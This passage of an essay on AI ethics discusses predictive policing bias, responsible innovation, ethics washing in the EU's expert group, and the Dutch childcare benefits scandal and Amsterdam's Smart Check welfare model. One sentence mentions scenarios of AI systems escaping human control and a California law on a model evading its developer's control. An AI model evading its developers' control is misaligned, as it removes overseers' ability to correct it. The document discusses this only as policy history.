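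Lum may well be right, but no trial could count against the theory if a difference in arrests is evidence of bias and no difference is evidence of deeper bias. Critics can avoid this problem by using a measure that does not depend on the police, as the Oakland study did with its health survey. If the survey had shown that most drug users lived in the two heavily policed areas, the claim that police records misrepresented drug crime would have failed.

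*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) tested several such claims by simulating 300 days of policing in Baltimore. It compared predictive policing with hot spots policing, an older approach that sends officers to places with a lot of past crime. Both produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer on average and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it could become the worse choice in the long run. In some simulations, the bias unexpectedly led to extra police in white neighbourhoods.

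These results support the claim that police records can reinforce themselves, but they count against any general claim that predictive policing must be worse than what it replaces or must target Black neighbourhoods. They come from a simulation, so they depend on assumptions about how officers find crime. No simulation can settle whether a city should respond to drug use with police at all, because that part of the structural argument is a moral judgement.

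### What a developer can do

Structural criticism gives developers more to do than its reputation suggests. The city's supplier could state whom its software might harm, check whether the errors recorded in the training data partly reflect where the city looked for them, or refuse the contract. But it cannot raise wages or build more homes, so much of the criticism is addressed to the city and to legislators.

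Refusing to build a system does not remove bias from the decision. Selbst and colleagues accept that the human judgements risk scores supplement are full of potential for bias. The same is true of older policing methods in the Baltimore simulation. A city that rejects the benefit software should therefore examine how its caseworkers currently choose which claims to investigate.

### Measuring without taking inequality for granted

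In *Against Relationality*, a reply to Birhane, St Johns argues that people who refuse to collect and classify data may hide the injustices they care about. Without statistics, nobody could show that Black women in the United States have the highest rate of pregnancy complications. St Johns adds that people can appeal to lived experience to support reactionary causes as easily as progressive ones.

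The reply overstates Birhane's position. Birhane writes that work on datasets can be part of the remedy, and cites measurements herself, such as the higher error rates of pedestrian detection systems for people with darker skin. But St Johns is right about what happens when nobody measures. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* reports that legal teams often advise companies not to collect sensitive demographic data unless the law requires it. This protects customers' privacy, but it may also prevent a company from finding out that it treats some of them worse. Balayn and Gürses want hard limits on access to sensitive data, even for audits, and warn against extra surveillance of minorities in the name of debiasing. Those limits would protect people, but if they were too tight, the independent audits that their report also recommends would have little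 data to use.

Causal analysis can measure a disparity while accounting for its history. Xiang (2021) argues that developers should be able to use data on race to counteract relationships in the data that result from race, rather than only checking that the model excludes race. In the bank's case, an analyst would ask how much of the 20-point gap in approvals arose because discrimination had lowered people's incomes. Comparing only applicants with the same income hides that part of the gap.

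Such an analysis needs assumptions about cause and effect that no one can confirm from the bank's records. Even a reliable answer would not settle who should pay for the damage. If the bank lent more to people who were unlikely to repay, some of them would end up deeper in debt. Cheaper, state-backed loans might help them more than a lower threshold, and would place some of the cost on a government that had allowed the discrimination.

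## Responsible innovation, responsible AI and ethics washing

Structural critics ask whether a city should use software at all, but they often have to ask after the city has bought it. Responsible innovation is an approach to research policy that raises this question earlier, while researchers can still change or abandon what they are making. "Responsible AI", a phrase that companies and governments use widely, usually means only controls on the risks of a product that someone has already decided to build, though it sounds like responsible innovation applied to AI.

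### Definitions of responsible innovation

The best-known definition of responsible research and innovation comes from René von Schomberg, then a European Commission official. He describes it as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and other members of society become responsive to each other. Together they consider whether an innovation and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Von Schomberg and Hankins (2019), in *International handbook on responsible innovation*, present this definition as the field's common ground.

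"Desirable" is the hardest requirement to meet. *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (von Schomberg, 2013) points out that governments formally check the safety, quality and efficacy of products before they go on sale, but have no comparable procedure for judging their benefits, which they leave to the market. A regulator might therefore ask whether the city's housing benefit software is accurate, but nobody has to show that claimants are better off with it.

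Someone then has to decide which benefits count. Von Schomberg turns to the goals in the EU's founding treaty rather than a shared idea of the good life, because people in modern societies don't have one. The goals include social justice, equality between women and men, environmental protection, economic growth and a competitive market economy. Elected governments agreed to these goals, which gives them more authority than a committee's preferences. But the goals can conflict, and the treaty does not rank them. For example, software that saves public money by discouraging eligible claimants would serve some goals at the expense of others.

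The European Commission made responsible innovation easier to administer in its research funding by dividing it into six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access, ethics and governance. Officials can check most of these, but a research team could recruit equal numbers of men and women and make all its papers free to read without ever discussing whether its product was desirable.

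The UK research councils, which distribute public money for research, supported a different version. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set it out in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), where they define responsible innovation as taking care of the future by looking after science and innovation together in the present. Their framework has four dimensions:

- Anticipation: researchers ask "what if?" about the intended and unintended effects of their work, without claiming to predict them.
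- Reflexivity: researchers and institutions examine their own assumptions and accept that other people may see the work differently.
- Inclusion: members of the public and other interested groups help to discuss the aims of the work as well as its risks.
- Responsiveness: those in charge can change the direction of the work, or stop it, because of what they have learned.

A research council that funds engineering and physical sciences adopted a version of the framework in 2013 under the headings "anticipate, reflect, engage and act". In *Towards a Framework for Responsible Innovation*, Owen (2014) lists synthetic biology, nanotechnology and finance among the fields where people had tried it.

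### The geoengineering trial

The four dimensions grew partly out of a British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Its researchers wanted to know whether particles released high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, as large volcanic eruptions do. Most of the project was laboratory work and computer modelling, but the researchers also planned an outdoor test in which engineers would pump water up a one-kilometre hose attached to a balloon above a disused airfield in Norfolk.

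The test would have released nothing except water, and an ordinary risk assessment would probably have let it go ahead. The research councils paying for SPICE added a further hurdle. An independent panel had to judge whether the team had

1. identified the risks and made them acceptable;
2. complied with the relevant regulations;
3. communicated the nature and purpose of the project clearly;
4. described the possible uses and effects of the technology, and arranged to keep them under review;
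5. planned how to find out what the public and other interested groups thought.

In June 2011 the panel found that the team had done enough on the first two points but not on the other three. The councils postponed the test that September, while campaigners were calling for its cancellation. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test. He cited the lack of rules for geoengineering research and a patent application by people connected with the project, which raised a possible conflict of interest. The rest of the research continued.

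The engineers saw the SPICE experiment as a test of a hose, but many campaigners saw it as a first step towards altering the climate, and measuring the hose could not have resolved their concern. Responsiveness distinguishes the review from a consultation, because the funders could hold back the test until the team had dealt with such concerns.

The case has limits as a model. The funders and the project's leader had the power to stop the project. People living near the airfield had no vote, nor did people in countries where large-scale sunlight reflection might one day change the rainfall. The patent application also contributed to the final decision, so the review alone may not have been enough. A company that pays for its own research has no outside funder to impose such a review.

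### What "responsible AI" usually means

Ryan and Stahl's *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* analysed 91 sets of AI guidelines and grouped accountability, liability and acting with integrity under the principle of responsibility. Accountability and liability mainly concern who answers for harm after it happens, whereas Stilgoe and colleagues are concerned with care for the future.

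Two prominent texts show how much of responsible innovation remains in responsible AI: Google's AI Principles, revised in February 2025, and the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency.

| Dimension | Google's AI Principles | NIST's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Google will develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and will test and monitor it | Organisations record a system's purpose, expected benefits, costs and likely effects on people |
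| Reflexivity | Google will keep learning as AI and its uses develop, but makes no commitment to question its own aims | Organisations record their assumptions, encourage critical thinking and involve staff from varied backgrounds |
| Inclusion | Google will use feedback mechanisms, and will engage with governments and civil society on shared challenges | Organisations collect and consider feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system |
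| Responsiveness | Google will use oversight and safeguards to reduce harm, but does not say when it would abandon a project | Organisations decide whether to proceed, and have a way to switch off systems that do not perform as intended |

Google's current principles leave nearly every judgement to Google, including what counts as a benefit and how much risk it justifies. In 2018, protests by employees led Google to withdraw from Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, cites this as a case where a technology company did not act only for profit, but adds that Google may also have feared for its reputation. After withdrawing, Google published principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Because the commitment was voluntary, Google was able to remove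 the list when it revised the principles in 2025.

NIST's risk management framework resembles responsible innovation in expecting an organisation to make a "go/no-go" decision after studying a system's context, and to reconsider later whether development should continue. But the organisation that hopes to sell or use the system makes both decisions, whereas SPICE had a review panel separate from its engineers.

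A supplier of the housing benefit software could follow NIST's framework, document the software's purpose, ask claimants for comments and conclude that the project should go ahead. Under responsible innovation, the city would talk to claimants before it advertised the contract, when it could still choose to simplify the form or hire more caseworkers.

The narrower idea has some merit. Risk controls are easier to specify and test than social desirability, and a patient benefits from accurate hospital software whether or not anyone held a public debate about it. The makers of general-purpose models also cannot discuss each use in advance, because other companies and the public invent many of them later.

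### Objections to responsible innovation

Early on, Owen and his colleagues, who supported responsible innovation, admitted in *Responsible research and innovation* that the idea may "intuitively feel right" but lacked clarity about its definition, practice and motivation.

In *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?* (2014), Michiel van Oudheusden argues that supporters of responsible innovation rely on deliberation without paying enough attention to power, both among the people deliberating and in the choice to deliberate at all. Someone has to decide who attends a meeting, what is on the agenda and which arguments count as reasonable. A city could invite claimants to discuss the wording of its automated letters without ever asking them whether software should choose whom to investigate. The meeting would be inclusive, but it would also make the city's earlier decision to use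 the software look more legitimate.

In *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation*, Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens (2015) argue that the literature takes for granted that innovation is technological, commercial and basically good. They also argue that it expects companies to behave in ways that markets discourage. A company often profits from knowing something its competitors don't, so it has a reason not to be transparent. Investors, who may lose their money if a product fails, have a reason not to share control with people who have invested nothing. Blok and Lemmens also doubt that anyone can foresee the effects of an innovation well enough to steer it.

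Von Schomberg's example of Kinect shows how hard it is to foresee the uses of a technology. Microsoft designed the motion sensor for video games, and surgeons later used it during keyhole operations. A panel that met before its release would probably have discussed children's screen time but not surgery.

This objection counts against prediction more than against responsiveness. If nobody can foresee how people will use a technology, it matters more that someone can change it later. The objection about markets is harder to answer. The research councils could make SPICE's engineers listen because they controlled the project's funding. For a company that finances its own AI, the nearest equivalent to that control is probably a law, a large customer or an organised workforce.

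### Principles without a profession behind them

Most AI ethics frameworks are written as principles, a format that has been fairly successful in medicine. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gives four reasons why it may work less well for AI.

The first is that doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal (fiduciary) duty to put the patient's interests first. A developer's duties are to an employer, whose duties are to its shareholders, and the benefit claimant is not the supplier's customer.

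Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, and doctors and lawmakers revised their standards after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition that defines what a good developer does.

Third, medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and records of earlier cases that help turn a principle into a decision, while AI developers have few proven methods for this. The city's supplier cannot tell from "be fair" whether to equalise false positive rates or the reliability of its flags. Mittelstadt adds that agreement on the principle does not justify either choice, so the supplier has to defend each step from principle to code separately.

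The last difference is accountability. A medical board can stop a doctor from practising, but a software engineer usually has no licence to lose.

Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on vague principles can hide real political disagreement. The comparison with medicine is a little more encouraging. Medicine's principles and codes did not prevent its scandals, but many of the mechanisms that now support those principles and codes came afterwards. AI ethics may be at an earlier stage of the same process, although nothing guarantees that it will continue.

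Hagendorff examined 21 major guidelines and asked why some topics appear so much more often than others. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of them. Only one covered AI's hidden harms, such as low-paid data labelling and energy use, and two covered protection for whistleblowers. None covered how industry funding affects AI research. Hagendorff argues that the most common topics are those for which engineers have technical remedies. A company can release a tool for measuring bias much more easily than it can give up its influence over university laboratories. This explanation is plausible, but it fits accountability poorly because software cannot decide who should answer for a mistake.

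The paper also describes an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill on whether ethics codes affect conduct. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven scenarios involving ethical decisions, such as whether to report a problem. Only some participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Their answers did not differ significantly from the other participants' answers in any scenario. This is decent evidence that reading a code changes little, but the experiment did not test what would happen if an employer trained its staff in the code and disciplined those who broke it.

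*Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), by Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark, examines the assumptions behind ethics statements from organisations such as OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit. The statements tend to present ethical concerns as universal, measurable problems for experts to handle. They treat AI's arrival as inevitable and ethics as a matter of design, so the response to a harmful system is to build a better one. A company's business model rarely gets the same scrutiny as its code. Under this approach, the supplier of the benefit software has an ethical duty to reduce its errors, but whether to sell cities a tool for suspecting their residents is a purely commercial decision.

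### Inside the EU expert group

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical language that makes an organisation look responsible, or helps it avoid binding rules, without changing what it does. In remarks reported by Times Higher Education, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger described it as cultivating ethical debates to postpone or avoid regulation.

Metzinger represented European universities in the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 guidelines. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies. Including lobbying associations, industry had 26 seats, half of the total. Four members were experts in ethics, and ten organisations worked on consumer protection and civil rights.

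The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI that conceals what it is. According to Metzinger, industry representatives pressed the group to remove the term "red lines". The final guidelines contain neither that term nor "non-negotiable", and discuss such uses as "concerns".

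Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also found the group too dominated by industry, and said that the head of the trade association Digitaleurope had worked to remove the red lines. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician from outside the group, had drafted text with Metzinger that the group left out. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019), he shares Metzinger's disappointment.

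Academics, rather than industry, prompted one of the deletions. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if it kept a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that escape human control, because they thought the scenarios were too speculative. The section then shrank to a footnote. Six years later, California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control.

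In an opinion article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject. He had a more basic objection to their title, arguing that only people can be trustworthy, so "trustworthy AI" directs attention away from the companies and governments that use the technology.

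Some evidence suggests that work on ethics delayed regulation. The same expert group was supposed to advise on legislation, but according to Klöver and Fanta, it interrupted that discussion in November 2018 because members feared that the guidelines would be late. The interruption caused a delay of some months, but this does not prove that anyone planned it.

More recent accusations concern ethicists who work for AI companies or take their money. Parviainen's *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* describes a "virtue economy" in which large technology companies buy ethics from university laboratories. *From Bioethics to AI Ethics*, an August 2026 post on the blog Biopolitical Philosophy, claims that companies typically hire ethicists to approve projects but refuse any change that would slow development or reduce profits.

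Outsiders can rarely test this claim because they mostly see the projects that went ahead. Companies seldom announce that they cancelled a product on an ethicist's advice. Better evidence would be a record of what the ethicists recommended and what the company did in response, which a company could publish if it wanted to rebut the charge.

### Who is missing from AI ethics

In responsible innovation, inclusion means that affected people help set the aims. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, examined how far AI ethics research mentions these people. They analysed 526 papers from the field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, from 2018 to 2021. They classified each paper as "concrete" if it discussed real systems or people, or "abstract" if it stayed with general principles, thought experiments or mathematics. They also rated how seriously each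 paper dealt with AI's unequal effects on different groups.

| Share of papers | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 41% | 59% |
| No mention of AI's effects on people or groups | 61% | 29% |
| Substantial or central discussion of unequal effects | 12% | 37% |

Over the four years, 40% of papers did not mention unequal effects and another 31% mentioned them only weakly. Of the papers that mentioned them weakly, 62% did not name the affected groups. Among papers that made unequal effects their main subject, 89% named the groups, most often by race or gender.

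Two people rated nearly every paper, and their ratings agreed closely. But they read only the abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion, so they would have missed any group mentioned only in the middle of a paper. Some papers, such as those proving that two fairness measures conflict, also have a good reason not to discuss particular groups. The figures stop in 2021, and by then the trend was clearly towards more attention to such groups.

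A paper may also mention an ethical problem without examining it closely. Birhane and colleagues found that many papers used ProPublica's data on the COMPAS reoffending tool to demonstrate a fairer algorithm, without asking why the police arrest some people more than others. They also rated a few papers "inadequate", including one on a Los Angeles project that predicted who would be arrested again so that the city could prepare social services for them. Birhane and colleagues thought the researchers had hardly considered how this would look to the people concerned. The criticism is reasonable, but it is a judgement about the project's values rather than a measurement, and someone who received help with housing as a result of the project might disagree.

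Decolonial scholars look for the same absence in relations between countries. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argue that AI companies can repeat colonial patterns when they extract data and cheap labour from poorer countries or test products there first. Their examples include Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tested its methods in Nigerian and Kenyan elections, intending to use them later in Britain and the United States. According to *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024), Birhane similarly argues that Western AI echoes colonial exploitation by making other regions dependent on it.

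The usual definitions of transparency and bias can miss the problem of dependence. Suppose an African city licenses software for managing benefits from a foreign company. The software might be well documented and equally accurate for every group, but the city could not modify it or afford to replace it. Local officials would have had no say in what the software counts as a household or an income.

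Broader representation in drafting guidelines would address only part of this. Few of the guidelines that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed came from Africa or Latin America. UNESCO's Recommendation improves on that because governments from every region adopted it, but a government can agree to a text without consulting the people in its own country who label data or claim benefits.

### Ethics bashing, and what became law

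If companies use ethics to avoid regulation, critics may conclude that ethics itself is the problem. Tafani comes close to this conclusion in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, which describes algorithmic fairness, at least until AI reaches human-level general intelligence, as nothing more than "cargo cult ethics" and a distraction from regulation. This goes too far, because ProPublica needed measures of fairness to show how unevenly COMPAS's errors fell on Black and white defendants.

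Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, calls this kind of dismissal "ethics bashing". She accepts that companies use ethics as a performance, but argues that critics make a related mistake when they equate moral philosophy with that performance. Philosophy is also a way to compare policies, including regulating companies instead of relying on their promises. Critics need it too, because accusing a company of pretending to be responsible requires some idea of what a responsible company would do.

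Van Maanen (2022) argues in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* that companies can "shop" for the principles that restrict them least, and attributes part of the problem to ethicists' focus on principles, dilemmas and theory. Politicizing data ethics would mean asking who gains from a system and who has the power to refuse it. Van Oudheusden asks similar questions about responsible innovation.

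The strongest evidence against dismissing the frameworks is that legislators later used them. The preamble to the AI Act refers to the expert group's seven requirements, and the Act turns several into duties. It also includes most of the abandoned red lines in some form.

| Proposed red line | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Nothing, because the Act does not cover purely military systems |
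| Scoring of citizens | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages |
| Automated identification by face | Bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions, and treats most other remote identification as high-risk |
| AI that conceals what it is | Requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |

If the guidelines were meant to prevent regulation, they failed. They may not have caused all of it, since campaigners, members of parliament and public scandals also pushed for the bans. In 2020, two ethicists from the expert group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had ignored its own experts in its White Paper on AI, a step towards the Act.

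Mittelstadt had proposed a stricter test, under which a principles-based approach could count as successful if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data AI systems process. The AI Act provides the unified framework but not the fiduciary duties. It gives the supplier of the benefit software legal duties, most of them still postponed, but does not require the supplier to put claimants' interests before its own.

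## Two Dutch welfare systems judged by each definition

The Dutch tax authority and the city of Amsterdam both used software to choose which benefit applications to investigate. The tax authority ran its model largely out of public view, and it became part of a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam designed its model to avoid a similar scandal and followed most of the advice in AI ethics frameworks, but abandoned it after a pilot. Both projects ended before the AI Act existed, so applying its definitions to them can show what such rules might have caught, but not whether anyone broke them.

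### The childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for the poorest families and a third for the richest. The tax authority pays in advance and later reclaims any excess. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

In 2013 the tax authority adopted a "risk classification model" to find applications that were likely to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked, mainly from the data protection authority's 2020 investigation and parliamentary documents. Developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect. The model had several dozen risk factors, and an application earned points for each one it met. The model also learned from experience, so the scoring could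 change without anyone reprogramming it. Applications with low scores were approved automatically, while those with the highest scores went to an official.

The model used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as one factor and gave higher scores to people without Dutch citizenship. The government told Amnesty that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor, which is hard to accept because the scores depended partly on whether someone was Dutch.

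In *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, an article in a Dutch law journal, Çapkurt (2025) lists other groups that the model selected unusually often, including single parents, city dwellers, and families with incomes below €20,000 or several children in care. Officials knew an application was high-risk but not why. Some later told the consultancy PwC that they may have searched a family's documents extra carefully to confirm the score.

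According to Amnesty, the authority suspended a family's payments as soon as the family was selected. Parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. The authority could reclaim everything, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late payment to the childcare provider. If parents it had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, it also assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence and refused to let them pay in instalments.

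The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents. Some lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke down. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The trade publication Computable reported that the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021 over the processing of applicants' nationality.

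Amnesty does not claim that the model caused all of this harm. Harsh repayment rules could ruin a family however officials had selected it.

### The childcare model under each definition

| Concept | What framework definitions would have caught | What critical definitions would have caught | What neither would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Parents did not know that a model scored them | Outsiders could not inspect the model or force a change | Repayment rules out of proportion to the error |
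| Explainability | Officials had no reasons for a score | Nobody had to justify treating foreigners as a risk | A family that understood its score would still have owed the money |
| Human oversight | Officials could not interpret the scores | Officials had an incentive to confirm them | Careful officials would still have had to apply harsh rules |
| Bias | Citizenship raised the score | Poorer families had more to repay for the same mistake | Which families would have escaped selection without the citizenship factor |
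| Responsible innovation | Nobody assessed the risks to human rights in advance | The system had to pay for itself through repayments | A parliament that wanted tougher action on fraud |

Explainability should have been fairly easy to provide, because the score was a sum of points. Amnesty calls the model a black box, and its self-learning part may have made the weights hard to justify. But the tax authority could still have shown officials which factors had added points to a family's score. In Burrell's terms, at least some of the opacity was secrecy rather than complexity. An official who saw that citizenship had counted against an applicant might have objected. Parents needed to know which document was missing, and an official could have told them that without knowing anything about the algorithm.

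The model officially had a human in the loop, as the government maintained that employees always decided whether a family was entitled to the benefit. By Sterz and colleagues' conditions, however, these employees lacked the knowledge to oversee the model. The incentives of their employer, the tax authority, also worked against fitting intentions, because it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its detection methods.

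Çapkurt doubts that anyone can now establish whether the model broke the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, because the surviving records do not show how scores influenced officials. The authority also reused scores in other investigations and to train other models. It proposed 561 suspicious addresses for joint inquiries with other agencies, 56 of them solely because of the score. If selection alone suspended a family's payments, as Amnesty reports, the case for a breach looks stronger than Çapkurt suggests, because the family would have lost money before any official looked at its file.

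A basic bias test would have detected the citizenship factor, but removing it would have left much of the inequality in place. Suppose a family from the poorest group and one from the richest each have a €15,000 childcare bill and forget a signature. The poorer family, reimbursed at 96%, has to repay €14,400, while the richer one has to repay about €5,000. Even a model with identical error rates for both would harm the poorer family far more.

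Some of the clearest discrimination occurred without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. They identified these applicants by searching a database, which an AI ethics framework might not count as AI. Critics who examine the whole institution, and not just its software, would have had no reason to exclude this case.

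Responsible innovation would have required asking whether a fraud system that had to pay for itself was desirable, but it relies on public deliberation for the answer. Çapkurt writes that the tax authority introduced the model quickly because the House of Representatives wanted tougher action on tax and benefit fraud. Participants in a public debate in 2013 might well have endorsed the model, unless they included the families most likely to be investigated.

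### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software to do the first screening of welfare applications. Caseworkers had been screening every application and sending suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. The city wanted the software to flag fewer people and be right more often. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to protect recipients from debt, since they have to repay any excess, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

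The two publications investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom whose *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the methods and results. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that learns how much each input should add to the score, so people can see what raised it. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

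The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers' prejudices could have affected the results, and the city admitted that labelling a case as worth investigating was partly subjective. Another drawback was that more than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city website, it had three objections:

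- The model used variables such as year of birth, which the council considered discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and some other variables, but carried on.

### The bias tests and the pilot

The city tested the first model in 2022 on real applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published results for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship.

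| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation who were flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was unfair to Dutch applicants by the second measure and to non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This was defensible, but it made the gap look smaller than it was for people who had done nothing wrong. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged when everyone in each group is counted, as in the third measure, and 70% more likely when only people who had done nothing wrong are counted, as in the fourth. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applications in the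 test needed investigation, compared with 47% of Dutch ones, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group could be wrongly flagged.

The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found a different bias. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

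To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that deserved investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. For cases that did not deserve it, the city did the reverse. This removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. But the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not tested for bias against parents.

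The pilot ran from spring to summer 2023. Smart Check assessed 1,582 applications and flagged 408, according to Çapkurt. The bias had reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

Some of this may have been chance. If 200 of the 408 flags were wrong and half the applicants were women, a 22% gap would mean about 110 wrongly flagged women and 90 men. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The city called its bias analysis inconclusive, which seems fair.

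The city and the journalists disagree about whether the model worked. The city's evaluation found that the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it was no more effective than caseworkers and led to more investigations. Lighthouse also reported that the model fully replaced manual screening during the pilot, which would have made a direct comparison impossible.

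In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the Smart Check project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte, which had developed the childcare model.

### Smart Check under each definition

| Concept | What framework definitions caught or approved | What critical definitions caught | What neither caught |
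|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The city registered the model and told applicants about it | Journalists obtained the code and found a bias that the city had not looked for | The unwritten criteria that caseworkers use |
| Explainability | Staff could see what had raised a score | Whether the city could justify judging people by those facts | Why the bias changed direction |
| Human oversight | Staff reviewed every flag, and an official could end the project | The people it scored could object but not stop it | What should replace the model |
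| Bias | Unequal wrongful flags, before correction and in the pilot | Suspicion of welfare recipients as a group | How much bias is acceptable |
| Responsible innovation | The city assessed the risks and evaluated a pilot before going further | Recipients' objection to scoring them at all | Who decides when recipients and officials disagree |

Amsterdam did well on both meanings of transparency. It told people about Smart Check on the application form and let them opt out, although nobody did. It also gave journalists the code and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results. Still, few outsiders have had such good access to a government model.

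The public record is less reliable. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for Smart Check in a national database, lists the system as out of use. But it still claims the model is better than staff at choosing cases to investigate and treats most groups more equally than the old process did. An inspector who checked only whether the city had published an entry would miss the problem with these claims.

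The explainable model helped staff much more than it helped anyone find bias. Reviewers had a checklist that included, among other things, whether the three most important data points clearly suggested a problem. Çapkurt could not establish whether the city gave flagged applicants similar reasons. The city found the model's bias by comparing results across groups, as Krishnan recommends.

Human oversight also worked at the level of the whole pilot, while most rules emphasise individual decisions. In each case, one employee checked the flag, another investigated if necessary, and a third made the final decision. The city also trained staff to avoid automation bias. These safeguards may have prevented individual mistakes, but the pilot ended because people studied the combined results and an official used his power to stop it. He was "in command" in the EU guidelines' sense and had political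 reasons to act. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm.

However, the stated reason for stopping sets an impossible standard. Amnesty International (2023) considers it practically impossible to develop such systems without bias, and Çapkurt points out that nobody can rule out bias with certainty. It is more useful to ask how much bias to accept, and compared with what. The city could have set a limit before the pilot, such as no more bias than its caseworkers showed. Setting that limit would still have required a political decision about which groups and errors mattered most.

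Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that no correction could make the project acceptable. He warned that balancing the results by nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain districts, worse off. The gap for parents grew, which supports his general point that correcting one bias can worsen another. But a bias test revealed that gap, which is also a reason to test more groups.

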